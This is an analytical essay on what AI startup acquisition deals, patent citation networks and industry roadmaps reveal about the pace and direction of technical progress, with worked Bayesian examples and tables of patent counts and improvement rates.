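The price per person in these deals does not fit what else is known about the quality of the teams or their technology. If it tracked quality, Poolside would be about twelve times as good as Contextual AI, and Character.AI about twenty times as good. Yet Google paid more per person for Character.AI than for any other startup in the table, without a clear plan for the technology. Contextual AI's chief executive, Douwe Kiela, co-wrote the 2020 paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, a method companies now use very widely, in which a model looks up relevant documents before it answers. Google got Kiela and more than 20 colleagues for about $100 million.

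The price per person also divides the fee by the number of engineers, although the two have little to do with each other because much of the fee goes to investors. Poolside plans to distribute the whole $6 billion to its investors by the end of 2027. Adept's investors had put in $414 million and recovered about that much. If Adept had raised twice as much to do the same work, its investors would probably have held out for a larger fee, which would have raised the price per person without any change in the technology.

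Competition between buyers also affects the price. Google's Windsurf deal came after OpenAI had set a price of $3 billion for the whole company. Mechanize had raised only $9.1 million, at a valuation of $500 million, before Google discussed paying $1.5 billion. Comparing price with money raised is a useful check on the sale of a whole company. It would give Mechanize a ratio of about 165 and World Labs just under 7, but Mechanize's ratio reflects how little money a small software team needs more than how well its methods work.

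A startup's valuation after the deal is also inconclusive evidence about its technology. Nvidia invested $1 billion in Poolside at a pre-money valuation of $12 billion, which seems to imply that Poolside without the 109 engineers was worth more than Nvidia had paid for them and the license together. But Nvidia helped set that valuation, and if it includes the $6 billion that Poolside has yet to pay out, the rest of the company was worth only $6 billion.

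### Other reasons for the deal

Some startups make these deals because they cannot afford enough computing power. Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy* (2026) describes a letter in which Poolside told its shareholders that, at the end of 2025, it had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 GPUs. It missed the deadline and lost the cluster. A startup in this position may have good methods but no way to prove it. However, Poolside's managers had an interest in blaming a lack of money, and investors might have moved faster if Poolside's results had impressed them more. The failure to raise the $2 billion is therefore slight evidence against the technology, but much weaker evidence than a failed experiment.

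Another reason is that few people have trained a large model from start to finish, and the skill carries over to a new employer even if their last model sold badly. The work that buyers give new staff supports this explanation. Nvidia wants Poolside's engineers to work on Nemotron, its own family of models. Sina reports that the Mechanize staff who joined Google work mainly on mid-training, a stage between pretraining and final tuning. Adept's chief executive, David Luan, went to run a research group at Amazon. All three buyers have put the newcomers on their own projects or plan to, which they would do whether or not the startup's projects were succeeding.

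Merger law explains the form of a license-and-hire deal better than it explains the buyer's motive. The companies that use the structure most are also the ones most likely to attract antitrust attention. Hutchinson names Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia, which were five of the seven largest public companies in the world. Companies that large have a reason to use the structure whether they want a startup's technology or only its engineers, so the structure is weak evidence of which they wanted.

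A company may also hire people to keep them away from a competitor. Benkert, Letina and Liu (2025), in *Startup Acquisitions*, work out when this is profitable. Their model has two rival firms and a startup in an unrelated market, so neither firm can be buying the startup to remove a competitor. The startup's staff may fit well or badly with either firm, and each firm knows only its own fit. Buying the startup raises a firm's profit by more than the startup was earning on its own if the fit is good, and by less if it is bad, in which case the deal destroys value. The first firm to discover the startup can make an offer, and if it does not acquire the startup, the other firm can make one.

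In an invented example, two firms each earn 100, and a startup earns 10 on its own, which is also its price. The first firm is a bad fit, so the new staff would raise its profit only to 106, or 96 after paying the price. Judged alone, the deal loses 4. But if the first firm does nothing and the second turns out to be a good fit, the second will buy the startup and become much stronger, and the first firm's profit will fall to 80. If λ is the probability that the second firm is a good fit, the first firm earns 100 − 20λ on average by doing nothing. When λ is above 0.2, this is less than 96, so the first firm should buy the startup despite the bad fit.

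The general rule is:

threshold for λ = (startup's profit + firm's current profit − firm's profit after a bad-fit deal, before paying) ÷ (firm's current profit − firm's profit if the rival makes a good-fit deal)

With the invented numbers, this is (10 + 100 − 106) ÷ (100 − 80) = 0.2. Benkert and colleagues call the result talent hoarding because the firm employs people who would be more productive elsewhere.

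Below the threshold, the first firm buys only if the fit is good, so a forecaster can treat a purchase as conclusive evidence of a good fit. A purchase above the threshold is no evidence of fit, because the firm would buy either way. A company's deals are therefore weaker evidence of fit when it has more to lose from a rival getting the staff. Google had a lot to lose when it negotiated with Mechanize, because its coding agents had a reputation for trailing those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

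The model applies to people more than to technology. If a firm's technology is worth more to a rival, the firm can sell or license it and both can profit, but it cannot sell its employees. Benkert and colleagues show that the chance to resell the technology even makes hoarding more common, because resale recovers part of the cost. Many of the licenses in these deals are non-exclusive, including all three of Nvidia's, which suggests that the buyers wanted exclusive access to the people rather than the technology. But the buyers may also have avoided exclusive licenses because they would look more like mergers to regulators.

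Hoarding probably does not explain every deal. The model fits best when a startup is young and few firms know about it. Hoarding becomes less common when several firms can bid at once, when the startup can bargain for a large share of the gain, or when a market has many competitors. Decart was well known and had several suitors, so the model applies less well to Amazon's purchase. Benkert and colleagues do not measure how often hoarding happens, and their evidence for it is mostly indirect, such as comments from industry insiders who blamed the technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023 partly on companies that had hired people to keep them from competitors.

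### What regulators found

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the Inflection deal in 2024 and, as Benkert and colleagues note, treated it as a merger. The CMA reasoned that Microsoft had gained most of Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots by hiring a team with shared know-how, rather than just individual employees, and licensing the technology that team had built.

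The CMA nevertheless cleared the deal that September, after its initial investigation, because Inflection was not a strong competitor. Pi had a very small share of UK chatbot use and had struggled to build a lasting audience, and the CMA saw little sign that business customers found Inflection's models especially attractive.

The CMA's finding is unusually direct evidence about the technology behind a license-and-hire deal, because the CMA can require companies to hand over internal documents. Microsoft paid $650 million and hired almost everyone at Inflection, whose products put little pressure on their rivals. A small market share does not prove that a model is bad, since OpenAI's ChatGPT had a long head start. But Inflection is a clear case in which a large payment did not indicate technology that was ahead of the field.

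The US Federal Trade Commission opened inquiries into the Inflection and Adept deals, and Hutchinson reports that both inquiries appear to have stalled after the change of administration. If regulators start to review license-and-hire deals as they review mergers, these deals will lose their main advantage. Buyers who only want staff might then go back to ordinary hiring, and the remaining license-and-hire deals would be better evidence about technology than those made since 2024.

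### How long the people stay

A license is worth much less to the buyer if the people who understand the technology leave. Benkert and colleagues cite several studies showing that employees who arrive through an acquisition leave at a higher rate than regular hires. In one of these, J. Daniel Kim used US Census records on technology startups and found that 33% of acquired workers left within a year, compared with 12% of similar regular hires. Verginer and colleagues found that biotechnology inventors also left more often after their company was sold.

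Kim's explanation is that acquired workers did not choose their new employer, so the figures may be a poor guide to license-and-hire deals, where each person can turn down the offer. Buyers can also pay people to stay. Decart's founders have committed to five years at Amazon, which will pay in several installments of cash and stock, according to a report in the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, summarized in Israel National News' *Amazon announces $7.5 billion deal for Israeli AI technology*.

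The AI deals are too few and too recent to give a reliable retention rate on their own. Suleyman still runs Microsoft's AI business. Windsurf's former chief executive, Varun Mohan, heads Google's coding platform, Antigravity, according to Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026). Shazeer, who cost Google the most per person, left for OpenAI in 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

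Departures are better evidence about fit than about technology. A study of the video game industry, cited by Benkert and colleagues, found that acquired employees were more likely to stay when their skills matched the buyer's needs. If most of a hired team leaves within a year or two, the forecaster should raise the probability that the buyer was hoarding staff or misjudged the fit. The technology may still work, because people who leave often join or found another startup and may continue the same research there.

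### The same evidence, 60% or 27%

Hypothetical numbers help show the difference between buying a company for its technology and hiring its staff, though nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose 100 startups are each developing a new AI method, and 20 of the methods will work, meaning that a frontier lab will adopt them within three years.

Suppose 20 of 100 startups have a method that works, and the chance of being sold at a high price to a buyer that mainly wants a working product is 30% for those startups and 5% for the rest. Such buyers would then buy 6 of the 20 startups whose methods work and 4 of the 80 whose methods fail, so a sale raises the probability that a startup's method works from 20% to 60%. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.05 = 6.

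Suppose that a license-and-hire deal also has a probability of 0.30 if the method works, but 0.20 if it does not. The second probability is this high because a startup whose method fails may still have excellent engineers, no money for computing power, or a rival eager to hire its staff. Buyers then make deals with 6 of the 20 startups whose methods work and 16 of the 80 whose methods fail. The method therefore works at 6 of the 22 startups with deals, or 27%, and the likelihood ratio is only 1.5.

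A commentator who treats a license-and-hire deal as a purchase of the whole company will report 60% when the evidence supports 27%. The lower figure depends heavily on the assumption that 20% of failures get a license-and-hire deal. If only 10% do, the probability rises to 6 out of 14, or 43%. If 30% do, it stays at 20%. The eight deals in the table aren't enough to estimate this share, which would take a list of comparable startups that got no deal and a judgement on each one's technology. Not every purchase of a whole company deserves a ratio of 6. AMD had enough other reasons to buy World Labs that a ratio of 1.3 already seemed generous.

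### When the buyer does get working technology

Some license-and-hire deals do involve technology that works, and Groq is the best example. It designs chips for inference, which means running a trained model. Long before the deal, customers could use Groq's chips through its cloud service and measure their speed, and Nvidia's engineers are as well placed as anyone to judge a chip. Investors had valued Groq at $6.9 billion three months before the deal, and Nvidia paid about $20 billion, nearly three times as much.

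People seem to account for much of the price even in Nvidia's $20 billion deal with Groq. The license is non-exclusive, so Groq still owns the designs. If the designs alone were worth most of $20 billion, investors should value Groq at close to that, but in August 2026 they valued it at $3.5 billion, in a funding round that Nvidia joined. Nvidia sells far more chips, so it may be able to earn more from the designs than Groq can, which would explain part of the gap. Nvidia also had a reason to weaken a competitor. The deal is good evidence that Groq's chips work, which few people doubted, but weaker evidence that they will replace Nvidia's own designs.

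The Decart deal is stronger evidence that the buyer wanted the technology. Decart had worked with Amazon since 2025, and some of its models already ran on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Amazon chose to buy Decart's optimization software outright and accept a regulatory review, which it might have avoided by taking a license. It also left Decart's video and simulation models out of the deal, which suggests that it picked out the specific technology it wanted. PYMNTS's *Amazon Acquires Tech and Staff From AI Startup Decart* (2026) quotes Amazon's announcement, in which the company linked the deal to its custom chips and to cheaper inference.

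The main evidence against Decart's technology is that another bidder, Anthropic, held talks to buy the company for about $6 billion and decided against it after due diligence, the inspection a buyer carries out before committing. Anthropic may have found a problem with the software, or judged that it was worth less than $6 billion to a company that doesn't sell chips to others. The withdrawal is still some evidence of weak technology, because a bidder is more likely to withdraw after an inspection if the technology disappoints.

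Buyers can already measure what both companies' technology does, such as running a model faster or at lower cost, so it is easier to verify than a new training method whose value depends on how it scales. But the deals have limited implications for AI progress, because cheaper inference lets companies serve more users and run longer experiments with the same chips but is not evidence that any particular route to more capable models will succeed.

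Several signs help to distinguish a deal for working technology from a deal for staff:

- The buyer used the technology in its own operations before the deal, as Amazon did with Decart's.
- The buyer accepted a cost or delay to own the technology when a license and some job offers would have been quicker.
- The people it hired keep developing the same technology. Engineers who move to the buyer's existing projects are a sign of a deal for staff.
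- Another company takes out a license later, without hiring anyone. Non-exclusive licenses make this possible, and a second licensee pays for the technology alone.
- Within a year or two, the buyer's product documentation names the technology, or the buyer releases something that depends on it.

A forecaster can use the first two signs as soon as the deal is announced. To continue the illustration, suppose that the buyer had already used the technology in 3 of the 6 license-and-hire deals where the method worked and in 2 of the 16 where it did not. If a forecaster finds earlier use, the probability that the method works is 3 out of 5, or 60%, the same as for a sale to a buyer that wanted a working product. Without earlier use, it is 3 out of 17, or 18%, slightly below the 20% that the forecaster started with.

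## Predicting technical progress from patents

Evidence from deals covers only startups that a buyer wanted. Patents cover many more companies, because inventors can apply without a buyer and patent offices eventually publish most applications. Albora and colleagues used patents to predict which companies would merge. Researchers at MIT have tried to use them for something more valuable, estimating how fast each technology will improve.

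### Measuring an improvement rate

The MIT group starts from a generalised form of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Many other technologies also improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, which gives an exponential curve:

q = q₀ × e^(k(t − t₀))

Here q is performance in year t, q₀ is performance in an earlier reference year t₀, and k is the improvement rate. When k is small, it nearly equals the yearly percentage gain, so a k of 0.05 means about 5% a year. At higher values, compounding makes the yearly gain noticeably larger than k. For example, a k of 0.36 multiplies performance by e^0.36 each year, a gain of 43%.

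Measuring k takes a long record of performance. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) describes the group's method. For each technology, researchers chose a measure that buyers care about, such as watts per dollar for solar panels, and collected values from scientific articles, magazines and industry reports. They kept only record-breaking values and plotted their logarithms against time. The slope of the line is k, which ranges from 0.012 for hybrid corn to 0.651 for optical telecommunication.

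The group has such records for only 30 technologies. In MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, Anuraag Singh, one of the researchers, says that in fields including software "such measures have rarely, if ever, been made." The patent method is meant to estimate k where nobody has measured it.

### Patent counts fail and early citations work

Patent counts, a measure of inventive effort, did not reliably predict how fast technologies improved in a study of 28 technologies with between 154 and 149,491 patents each. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) found a correlation of 0.33 between the number of patents and the improvement rate k, which could easily be chance in a sample that small. Citing more scientific papers and borrowing more from other fields predicted k even less well, and neither was reliably linked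 to faster improvement.

The best of the ten statistics Benson and Magee tried was the average number of citations a patent receives within three years of publication, which had a correlation of 0.76 with k, the improvement rate. It explained 53% of the variance in improvement rates, and adding the average publication year of the patents raised that to 64%. Technologies that improve faster tend to have newer patents that other inventors cite soon after publication. Benson and Magee think important and quickly used inventions cause both the citations and the progress, and that citations don't themselves cause progress.

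Their fitted formula is:

k = 0.141 × (citations within three years) + 0.0155 × (average publication year) − 31.197

For the average technology in the sample, with 2.96 early citations and an average publication year of 2000.7, the formula gives a k of 0.23, which matches the sample's actual mean. The coefficients to use are those in Benson and Magee (2016), *Correction*, because the original article rounded 0.0155 to 0.02. With the rounded figure, the same technology would have a k above 9 and would improve by a factor of about ten thousand every year.

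Early citations have practical drawbacks because they take three years to accumulate and their number depends on citation habits in the field, which change over time.

### From citations to centrality

The group's later method replaces early citations with a measure of position in the whole network of US patents. It has five steps.

1. **Group patents into technology domains.** A technology domain is a set of patents that serve the same function using the same body of knowledge. Many patents carry both a US and an international classification, and the group takes the overlap between two matching classes. Milling machines, for example, are the patents in both US class 409 and international class B23C.

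2. **Measure each patent's centrality.** This is the number of chains of citation that pass through it. If three chains lead back from a patent to older inventions and four lead forward to newer ones, its centrality is 3 × 4 = 12. A plain citation count would miss everything beyond the immediate neighbours.

3. **Correct for field and age.** Some fields cite more than others, and older patents have had longer to collect citations. The researchers shuffle the network's citations at random 1,000 times, while preserving how many run between each pair of patent classes and years. Suppose a patent lies on 500 chains in the real network, against an average of 300 in the shuffled ones with a standard deviation of 100. Its score is (500 − 300) ÷ 100 = 2. They then rank it against other patents of the same year, so one that beats 90% of them gets 0.90.

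4. **Score what the domain cites.** A new patent has no citations yet, so the researchers use the average centrality of the patents that it cites. They can calculate this on the day of publication. The average over all patents in the domain is X, a number between 0 and 1.

5. **Fit the measured rates to X.** A regression on the 30 technologies with known rates gives the formula, which then works for any domain with a set of patents.

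The formula is:

k = e^(6.22X − 4.97) × e^(σ²/2)

σ measures the uncertainty of the predicted logarithm of k. The factor containing σ corrects for an upward skew when the logarithm is converted back to k, and it adds between 11% and 17% in the published estimates. Each rise of 0.1 in X multiplies the predicted k by 1.86, so a domain with an X of 0.5 has a predicted k of about 0.17, and one with an X of 0.6 has a predicted k of about 0.32.

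The proposed explanation is that technologies whose patents cite central inventions can draw on progress elsewhere. In chipmaking, for example, the group found that better lasers were a principal reason circuits kept shrinking, according to a Wall Street Journal column quoted in an economist's post, Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021).

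### How well centrality predicts measured rates

Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, compared centrality with other patent statistics. They repeatedly split the 30 technologies into random halves, fitted a formula to one half and used it to predict improvement rates in the other. They did this with the patents available in each year up to 2015. Centrality gave the most reliable predictions, and the formula depended little on which technologies or years they used. It accounted for 64% of the variance in improvement rates. Benson and Magee's figure is the same by coincidence, since they used other statistics and two fewer technologies.

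The table gives the measured and predicted rates that Triulzi and Magee published for eight of the 30 technologies, so forecasters can see how large the individual errors are.

| Technology | Performance measure | Measured k | Predicted k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | Transistors per chip | 0.432 | 0.454 |
| Processor chips | Transistors per chip | 0.363 | 0.436 |
| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 0.095 | 0.161 |
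| Optical telecommunication | Bandwidth and distance per dollar | 0.651 | 0.375 |
| Genome sequencing | Base pairs per dollar | 0.293 | 0.124 |
| Permanent magnets | Energy per unit of volume | 0.048 | 0.179 |
| Hybrid corn | Bushels per acre | 0.012 | 0.048 |
| Electronic computation | Computations per second | 0.330 | 1.020 |

The prediction is within a factor of two of the measured rate for 21 of the 30 technologies. This is a generous test, because the published formula comes from the same 30. The method separates fast technologies from slow ones well but predicts individual rates poorly. Its prediction for genome sequencing is particularly far off. The measured record for sequencing ends in 2004, and a few years later a new generation of machines made the cost fall much faster still.

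*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) sorts 97.2% of US patents into 1,757 domains and uses the method to predict an improvement rate for each, from 1.9% to 228.8% a year. MIT News reports a range of 2% to 216% for the version published in 2021, with mechanical devices for removing hair and wrinkles at the bottom and "dynamic information exchange and support systems integrating multiple channels" at the top. More than 80% of the domains are predicted to improve by less than 25% a year. As in the 2015 study, having many patents was not a strong sign of a fast rate.

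The researchers have since founded a company, TechNext, to sell the forecasts and have applied for a patent on the method. That gives them a financial interest in the method's success, but they have published the data for the 30 technologies, so anyone can repeat the calculation above.

### What the method predicts for software and AI

Singh and colleagues found the fastest improvement in software, and MIT News reports that most of the domains outpacing computer chips are software and algorithms. Their estimate for robotics is 18.5% a year, just under the 19% average for all domains, according to the column quoted by Supply Side Liberal. That figure is some reason to doubt that AMD's purchase of World Labs means robots will soon improve as fast as chatbots, although it is based mostly on patents from before large AI models were used in robots.

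The software predictions are weakly supported because none of the 30 measured technologies is software. The fastest measured rate is 0.651, so any prediction above that extrapolates beyond the data. Electronic computation, the closest of the 30 to software, has the highest X, and the method predicted a rate about three times too high for it. If the curve flattens at high X, the fastest software rates are probably overestimated too.

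Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee (2024), in *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network*, applied the method to AI. They identified 19,978 US patents on AI, granted up to September 2020, and sorted them by technique and by application. AI as a whole had a higher predicted rate than any of the 30 measured technologies except optical telecommunication. Among applications, natural language generation (writing text) had the highest predicted k, at 1.96, compared with 1.2 for dialogue, 0.59 for robotics and 0.47 for computer vision.

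These patents all predate ChatGPT, so the ranking of applications was a real success. The predicted rates are harder to check because there is no agreed measure of how well a machine writes. As a rough comparison, METR estimated in March 2025 that the length of software tasks AI can finish had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That gives a k of about 1.2, roughly in line with the predictions for language. But METR measured software tasks rather than writing, so the match could be luck.

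The ranking of techniques proved to be a poor forecast. Rule-based machine learning, which looks for many local rules in data instead of one overall model, ranked first with a k of 0.92. Neural networks and deep learning, which include all current language models, ranked below the average for AI techniques. Rezazadegan and colleagues called this perhaps the most striking result of the study. They suggested that deep learning could hit a bottleneck in computing power and that other techniques could become more significant.

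Instead, deep learning produced every leading model of the following years, partly because companies spent money to ease the bottleneck. IFI CLAIMS's *Inventing AI* (2026) cites an estimate that five large technology companies will spend $741 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Rezazadegan and colleagues had assumed that extra spending does not speed up a technology with a low rate of improvement. In their defence, nobody has shown that rule-based learning improved more slowly when measured on its own scale. But a forecaster had to predict which technique the big labs would rely on, and the patent data pointed to the wrong one.

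The method also assumes a constant k, so it can't predict a change of pace such as the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024. Centrality gives at most a reason to expect AI to improve quickly, and a forecaster can now get that from the direct measures.

### Patents and the race between labs

Patents might still help with the question of which lab will lead. IFI CLAIMS, a patent-data company, counts applications each year. Its figures for AI applications in the United States in 2025 are:

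| Company | US AI applications, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Samsung | 682 |
| Google | 671 |
| Microsoft | 585 |
| IBM | 460 |
| Nvidia | 401 |
| Qualcomm | 300 |
| OpenAI | 27 |
| Anthropic | 7 |
| DeepSeek | None found |
| xAI | None found |

Worldwide, Samsung had 2,162, Huawei 1,822 and Google 1,672, against 35 for OpenAI and 8 for Anthropic.

Ranking companies by these counts would put Samsung first and Anthropic almost last. Samsung filed 97 times as many US applications as Anthropic, but it does not compete to build the best model. Of the six largest filers in the table, only Google does. The four companies with few or no applications all train models at or near the frontier. IFI CLAIMS picked those four because investors and reporters follow them, so the table exaggerates the contrast. Still, it gives no reason to think that companies with many patents are more likely to lead, and the likelihood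 ratio in Bayes' rule for a large patent count is about 1 or lower.

IFI CLAIMS, which sells patent data, advises investors to "take time to examine the patents" before betting on a winner of the AI race. Its own patent counts are the best argument against using patent data to pick that winner.

Growth in one company's filings is not much better evidence. About two years earlier, IFI CLAIMS had found fewer than five patents from OpenAI. The increase since then may reflect more research, but a company that expects to go public also hires more patent lawyers and has more reason to fear lawsuits. OpenAI has pledged to use its patents only in defence.

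### Why the leading labs file so little

A patent gives a lab little protection for a training method. Training happens inside a company's own data centres, so the lab would have trouble finding out whether a rival was using its method and could rarely enforce the patent. Patenting the method would also reveal to every rival how it works.

A lab can also expect its method to be out of date before a patent is granted, because examination commonly takes two years or more and labs now finish new models within months. Secrecy costs nothing and takes effect immediately. When Anthropic removed the details of its techniques from METR's report, it protected the same kind of information that a patent would have made public.

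In Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026), IFI CLAIMS marketing manager Lily Iacurci describes strategies ranging from large patent portfolios to a few defensive patents to "leaning more heavily on trade secrets." xAI founder Elon Musk has called patents "for the weak."

Labs have more reason to patent features that customers can see, because anyone can open a rival's product and check whether it has copied, for example, the way a chatbot lets users edit text beside the conversation. OpenAI's filings fit this pattern. *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, a 2026 update from the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization, finds that they cover interfaces, code generation, image generation and text editing, but not the design of its underlying models. Exceptions include an OpenAI application on responses that use a chain of reasoning and an Anthropic one on training agents to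 automate tasks, both noted by IFI CLAIMS. Still, a forecaster can learn more from a few dozen documents about which products a lab wants to defend than about why its next model will be better.

Owning an important patent does not by itself put a company ahead. Google holds a patent on the transformer, but its researchers also published the design, and every major AI lab now uses it. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the product that made the transformer famous.

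Secrecy makes the centrality method less reliable, as well as the counts. If labs stop patenting their best ideas, later patents can't cite them, and the network loses the links that would have marked the field as important. Labs also release free software and publish papers, neither of which appears in the patent network unless someone patents the same idea. The patents that remain in a category such as "neural networks" come disproportionately from large companies with legal departments. This may partly explain why deep learning scored below average.

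### Bought patents

Companies also own patents on inventions they did not make. At the end of 2011, Facebook held 56 US patents. In April 2012, a few weeks after Yahoo sued it for patent infringement, Facebook agreed to buy about 650 patents and applications from Microsoft for $550 million. The purchase increased its portfolio more than tenfold without any new inventions by its own engineers.

Deals for AI startups can also distort patent counts by company. When a company buys a startup outright, it gets the startup's patents, so a count by current owner includes anything World Labs had filed in AMD's total. After a license-and-hire deal, the startup keeps its patents, so a count of Nvidia's would leave out Groq's. To find where an invention came from, forecasters should use the original applicant and the named inventors, though a search by company name can still miss applications filed by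 an affiliate or a founder.

### Eighteen months of silence

Patent offices generally publish an application 18 months after its first filing date. In the United States, an applicant who does not seek protection abroad can ask the office to keep the application secret until the patent is granted, which may take longer than 18 months.

Because of this delay, most applications from the second half of 2025 were still secret when IFI CLAIMS released the counts in the table of filings in July 2026. The counts therefore probably cover applications that became public in 2025, most of which companies wrote in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic was much smaller then, so its seven applications reflect the company as it was two or three model generations earlier.

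Young startups have almost no public patent record. World Labs was two years old when AMD agreed to buy it, so only filings from about its first six months could have been public. A forecaster who checked them before the deal would have learned almost nothing.

WIPO's counts of patents on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content, show the effect of the delay in a fast-moving field. Patents published in 2023 covered 881 new inventions based on large language models and 2,370 based on generative adversarial networks, an older technique that trains two networks against each other and was popular for making images. The older technique still looked almost three times as important, although ChatGPT had been public since November 2022 and GPT-4 since March 2023. By 2025, the counts were more than 14,100 for language models and 5,245 for adversarial networks. Patent counts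 therefore reflected the importance of language models about two years after it was widely recognized.

### What patents can still show

Patents are most useful for questions other than who has the best model, such as where companies and countries are putting their effort. WIPO counts patent families, each of which groups the filings that protect one invention in different countries. The number of generative AI families doubled from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025. Inventors in China account for more than 43,000 over the two years, or about three quarters. Patent families from the US rose from about 1,185 in 2023 to more than 4,380 in 2025. Growth this fast in so many places is good evidence that investment in generative AI spread far beyond a few labs after ChatGPT.

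The national totals need careful handling. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group better known for financing AI than for training it, published nearly 3,000 generative AI patent families in 2025, almost all of them filed in 2023. That is about a sixth of the worldwide increase for the year. SoftBank became the world's largest owner of such patents. WIPO's *Top Generative AI Patent Trends in 2025* ranks Ping An, a Chinese insurer, third and the State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, sixth, one place ahead of Google.

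A better measure of serious effort is the number of inventions that a company pays to protect in more than one country. WIPO found 3,297 of these in 2025, about 9% of the total. Chinese applicants file mostly at home, so their lead is smaller by this measure, though applicants will later extend some recent filings abroad. Neither measure captures DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose model alarmed American investors in early 2025, since IFI CLAIMS found no patents on its technology.

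Patent totals also depend heavily on definitions. WIPO counts more than 435,000 published AI patent families for 2025, while IFI CLAIMS counts 209,518 AI applications. A forecast that AI patents will double is useful only if it specifies which source's count will settle it.

Patents can also show where products are heading, especially at large companies that file routinely. IFI CLAIMS found that applications on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) rose 59% worldwide in two years. Nvidia had the most, with 225, followed by Google with 222 and Microsoft with 217. Nvidia's main business is chips, so its lead is a useful sign of an ambition in software. WIPO's count of generative AI inventions for writing code rose from 339 in 2023 to 1,616 in 2025. But products tend to arrive before the patent data. Coding assistants were already on sale when those applications became public,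 so the counts confirm a trend more often than they predict one.

Patents are most useful for predicting progress in hardware. Chips take years to design, so a patent application may still be published before the product is released. Competitors can also buy a chip and take it apart, which makes secrets harder to keep and infringement easier to prove. The centrality method's predictions for memory chips, processor chips and photolithography (printing circuits with light) were all within about a quarter of the measured rates. The important chip companies also file for patents. TSMC, which makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia and others, received 4,194 US patents in 2025, 5% more than the year before, according to an IFI CLAIMS press release carried by Medianet (2026).

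A forecaster can therefore use patent-based rates as one input when estimating how quickly computing power will get cheaper. That estimate helps predict the pace of AI progress, but only partly, because progress also depends on how well labs use the chips. It does not help predict which lab will lead, since competing labs can mostly buy the same chips.

### Has the patent office changed what companies file?

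Filing behaviour depends partly on what patent offices will accept. US law doesn't allow patents on abstract ideas, and examiners have often treated mathematical methods as abstract ideas. In April 2025 a federal appeals court held, in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, that a company can't get a patent merely for applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data.

The patent office then moved in the opposite direction, toward allowing patents on improvements to machine learning itself. In September 2025 a review panel that included the office's director, John Squires, withdrew a rejection in *Ex parte Desjardins*. The application, from Google DeepMind researchers, described a way to train one model on several tasks in turn without losing its ability on the earlier ones. The panel treated this as a technical improvement in how the model works. In November the office made the decision binding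 on its own judges.

Labs have kept this kind of invention secret, so the change could bring more training methods into the patent record. The evidence so far doesn't show that it has. IFI CLAIMS reports that US applications and grants in AI rose steeply from 2018 to 2023, then levelled off before the decision. Its press release on the 2025 figures gives two possible reasons for the general weakness in US patenting, a shift to trade secrets and the lingering effects of the pandemic, without choosing between them. Its *2025 U.S. Trends & Insights* puts the total for all fields at 393,344 applications and 323,272 grants. Most applications filed after the decision will not be public until the middle of 2027.

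Easier rules also may not change much at the frontier labs. The *Desjardins* decision made patents on training methods easier to get, but it didn't make infringement easier to detect. US law also requires a human inventor, and a lab may have trouble naming the person who conceived an invention if AI did most of the thinking. Claude already does a growing share of Anthropic's research.

When the rules do change, a forecaster should avoid reading the resulting change in patenting as technical progress. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) applied the MIT method to corn. Because patenting practice had changed after 2005, the paper estimated the improvement rate separately from patents filed up to that year and from a set that ran to 2013. A forecaster could do the same for AI patents, with a break at November 2025. A forecaster could also predict whether,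 by the end of 2027, OpenAI and Anthropic together will have at least 20 published US applications that were filed after the break and whose claims cover the training of a model. On the present record, 15% would be a reasonable probability.

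## Reading roadmaps and job postings

Patent offices publish most applications 18 months after filing, so patents describe work that a company did some time ago. Roadmaps and job postings become public at once and describe work that a company intends to do. A company publishes a roadmap to tell customers, suppliers or investors what it plans to achieve by a certain date, and it advertises a job because it plans to have someone do that work.

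Companies can easily announce goals, so an announcement should raise a forecaster's estimate of success only if companies announce such goals more often when the goals are within reach. That is most likely when engineers already know a method that would achieve the goal, and when somebody loses money if the company misses its deadline.

### The semiconductor industry's roadmap

The longest record of dated technical goals comes from chipmaking. ITRS (2001), an edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, traces the series to a plan that the US Semiconductor Industry Association first drew up in 1992 and reissued in 1994 and 1997. Each of those editions covered the next 15 years. Industry groups from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States later produced the roadmap together.

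The roadmap helped bring about the progress it predicted. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, chemicals, wafers and test equipment, which come from different companies. A supplier earns nothing from a part that is ready two years before the others, and loses its customers if the part is two years late. The shared schedule let each company invest, expecting the others to be ready at about the same time.

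The committees were good at predicting which problems would come next. In the 2001 edition, they warned that the insulating layer inside transistors was getting too thin to stop current leaking through it, and that chipmakers might need a new class of insulating material by around 2005. Intel began selling chips with such a material in 2007.

They did much worse on clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second. Until 2000 the roadmap assumed that clock speeds would double with each generation of chips, with smaller transistors and dividing the work into shorter steps each contributing a factor of about 1.4. The 2005 edition still projected growth of about 17% a year until 2022. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Executive Summary* (2007) cut the long-range rate to about 8%, because speeds had already begun to level off and faster chips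 would have produced more heat than affordable cooling could remove.

The 2007 edition started from a clock speed of 4.7 GHz. Growth of 17% a year would have raised that to about 50 GHz in 2022, and the corrected rate of 8% would have raised it to about 15 GHz. The fastest desktop processors on sale in 2022 ran at just under 6 GHz, so even the corrected forecast was more than double the actual speed.

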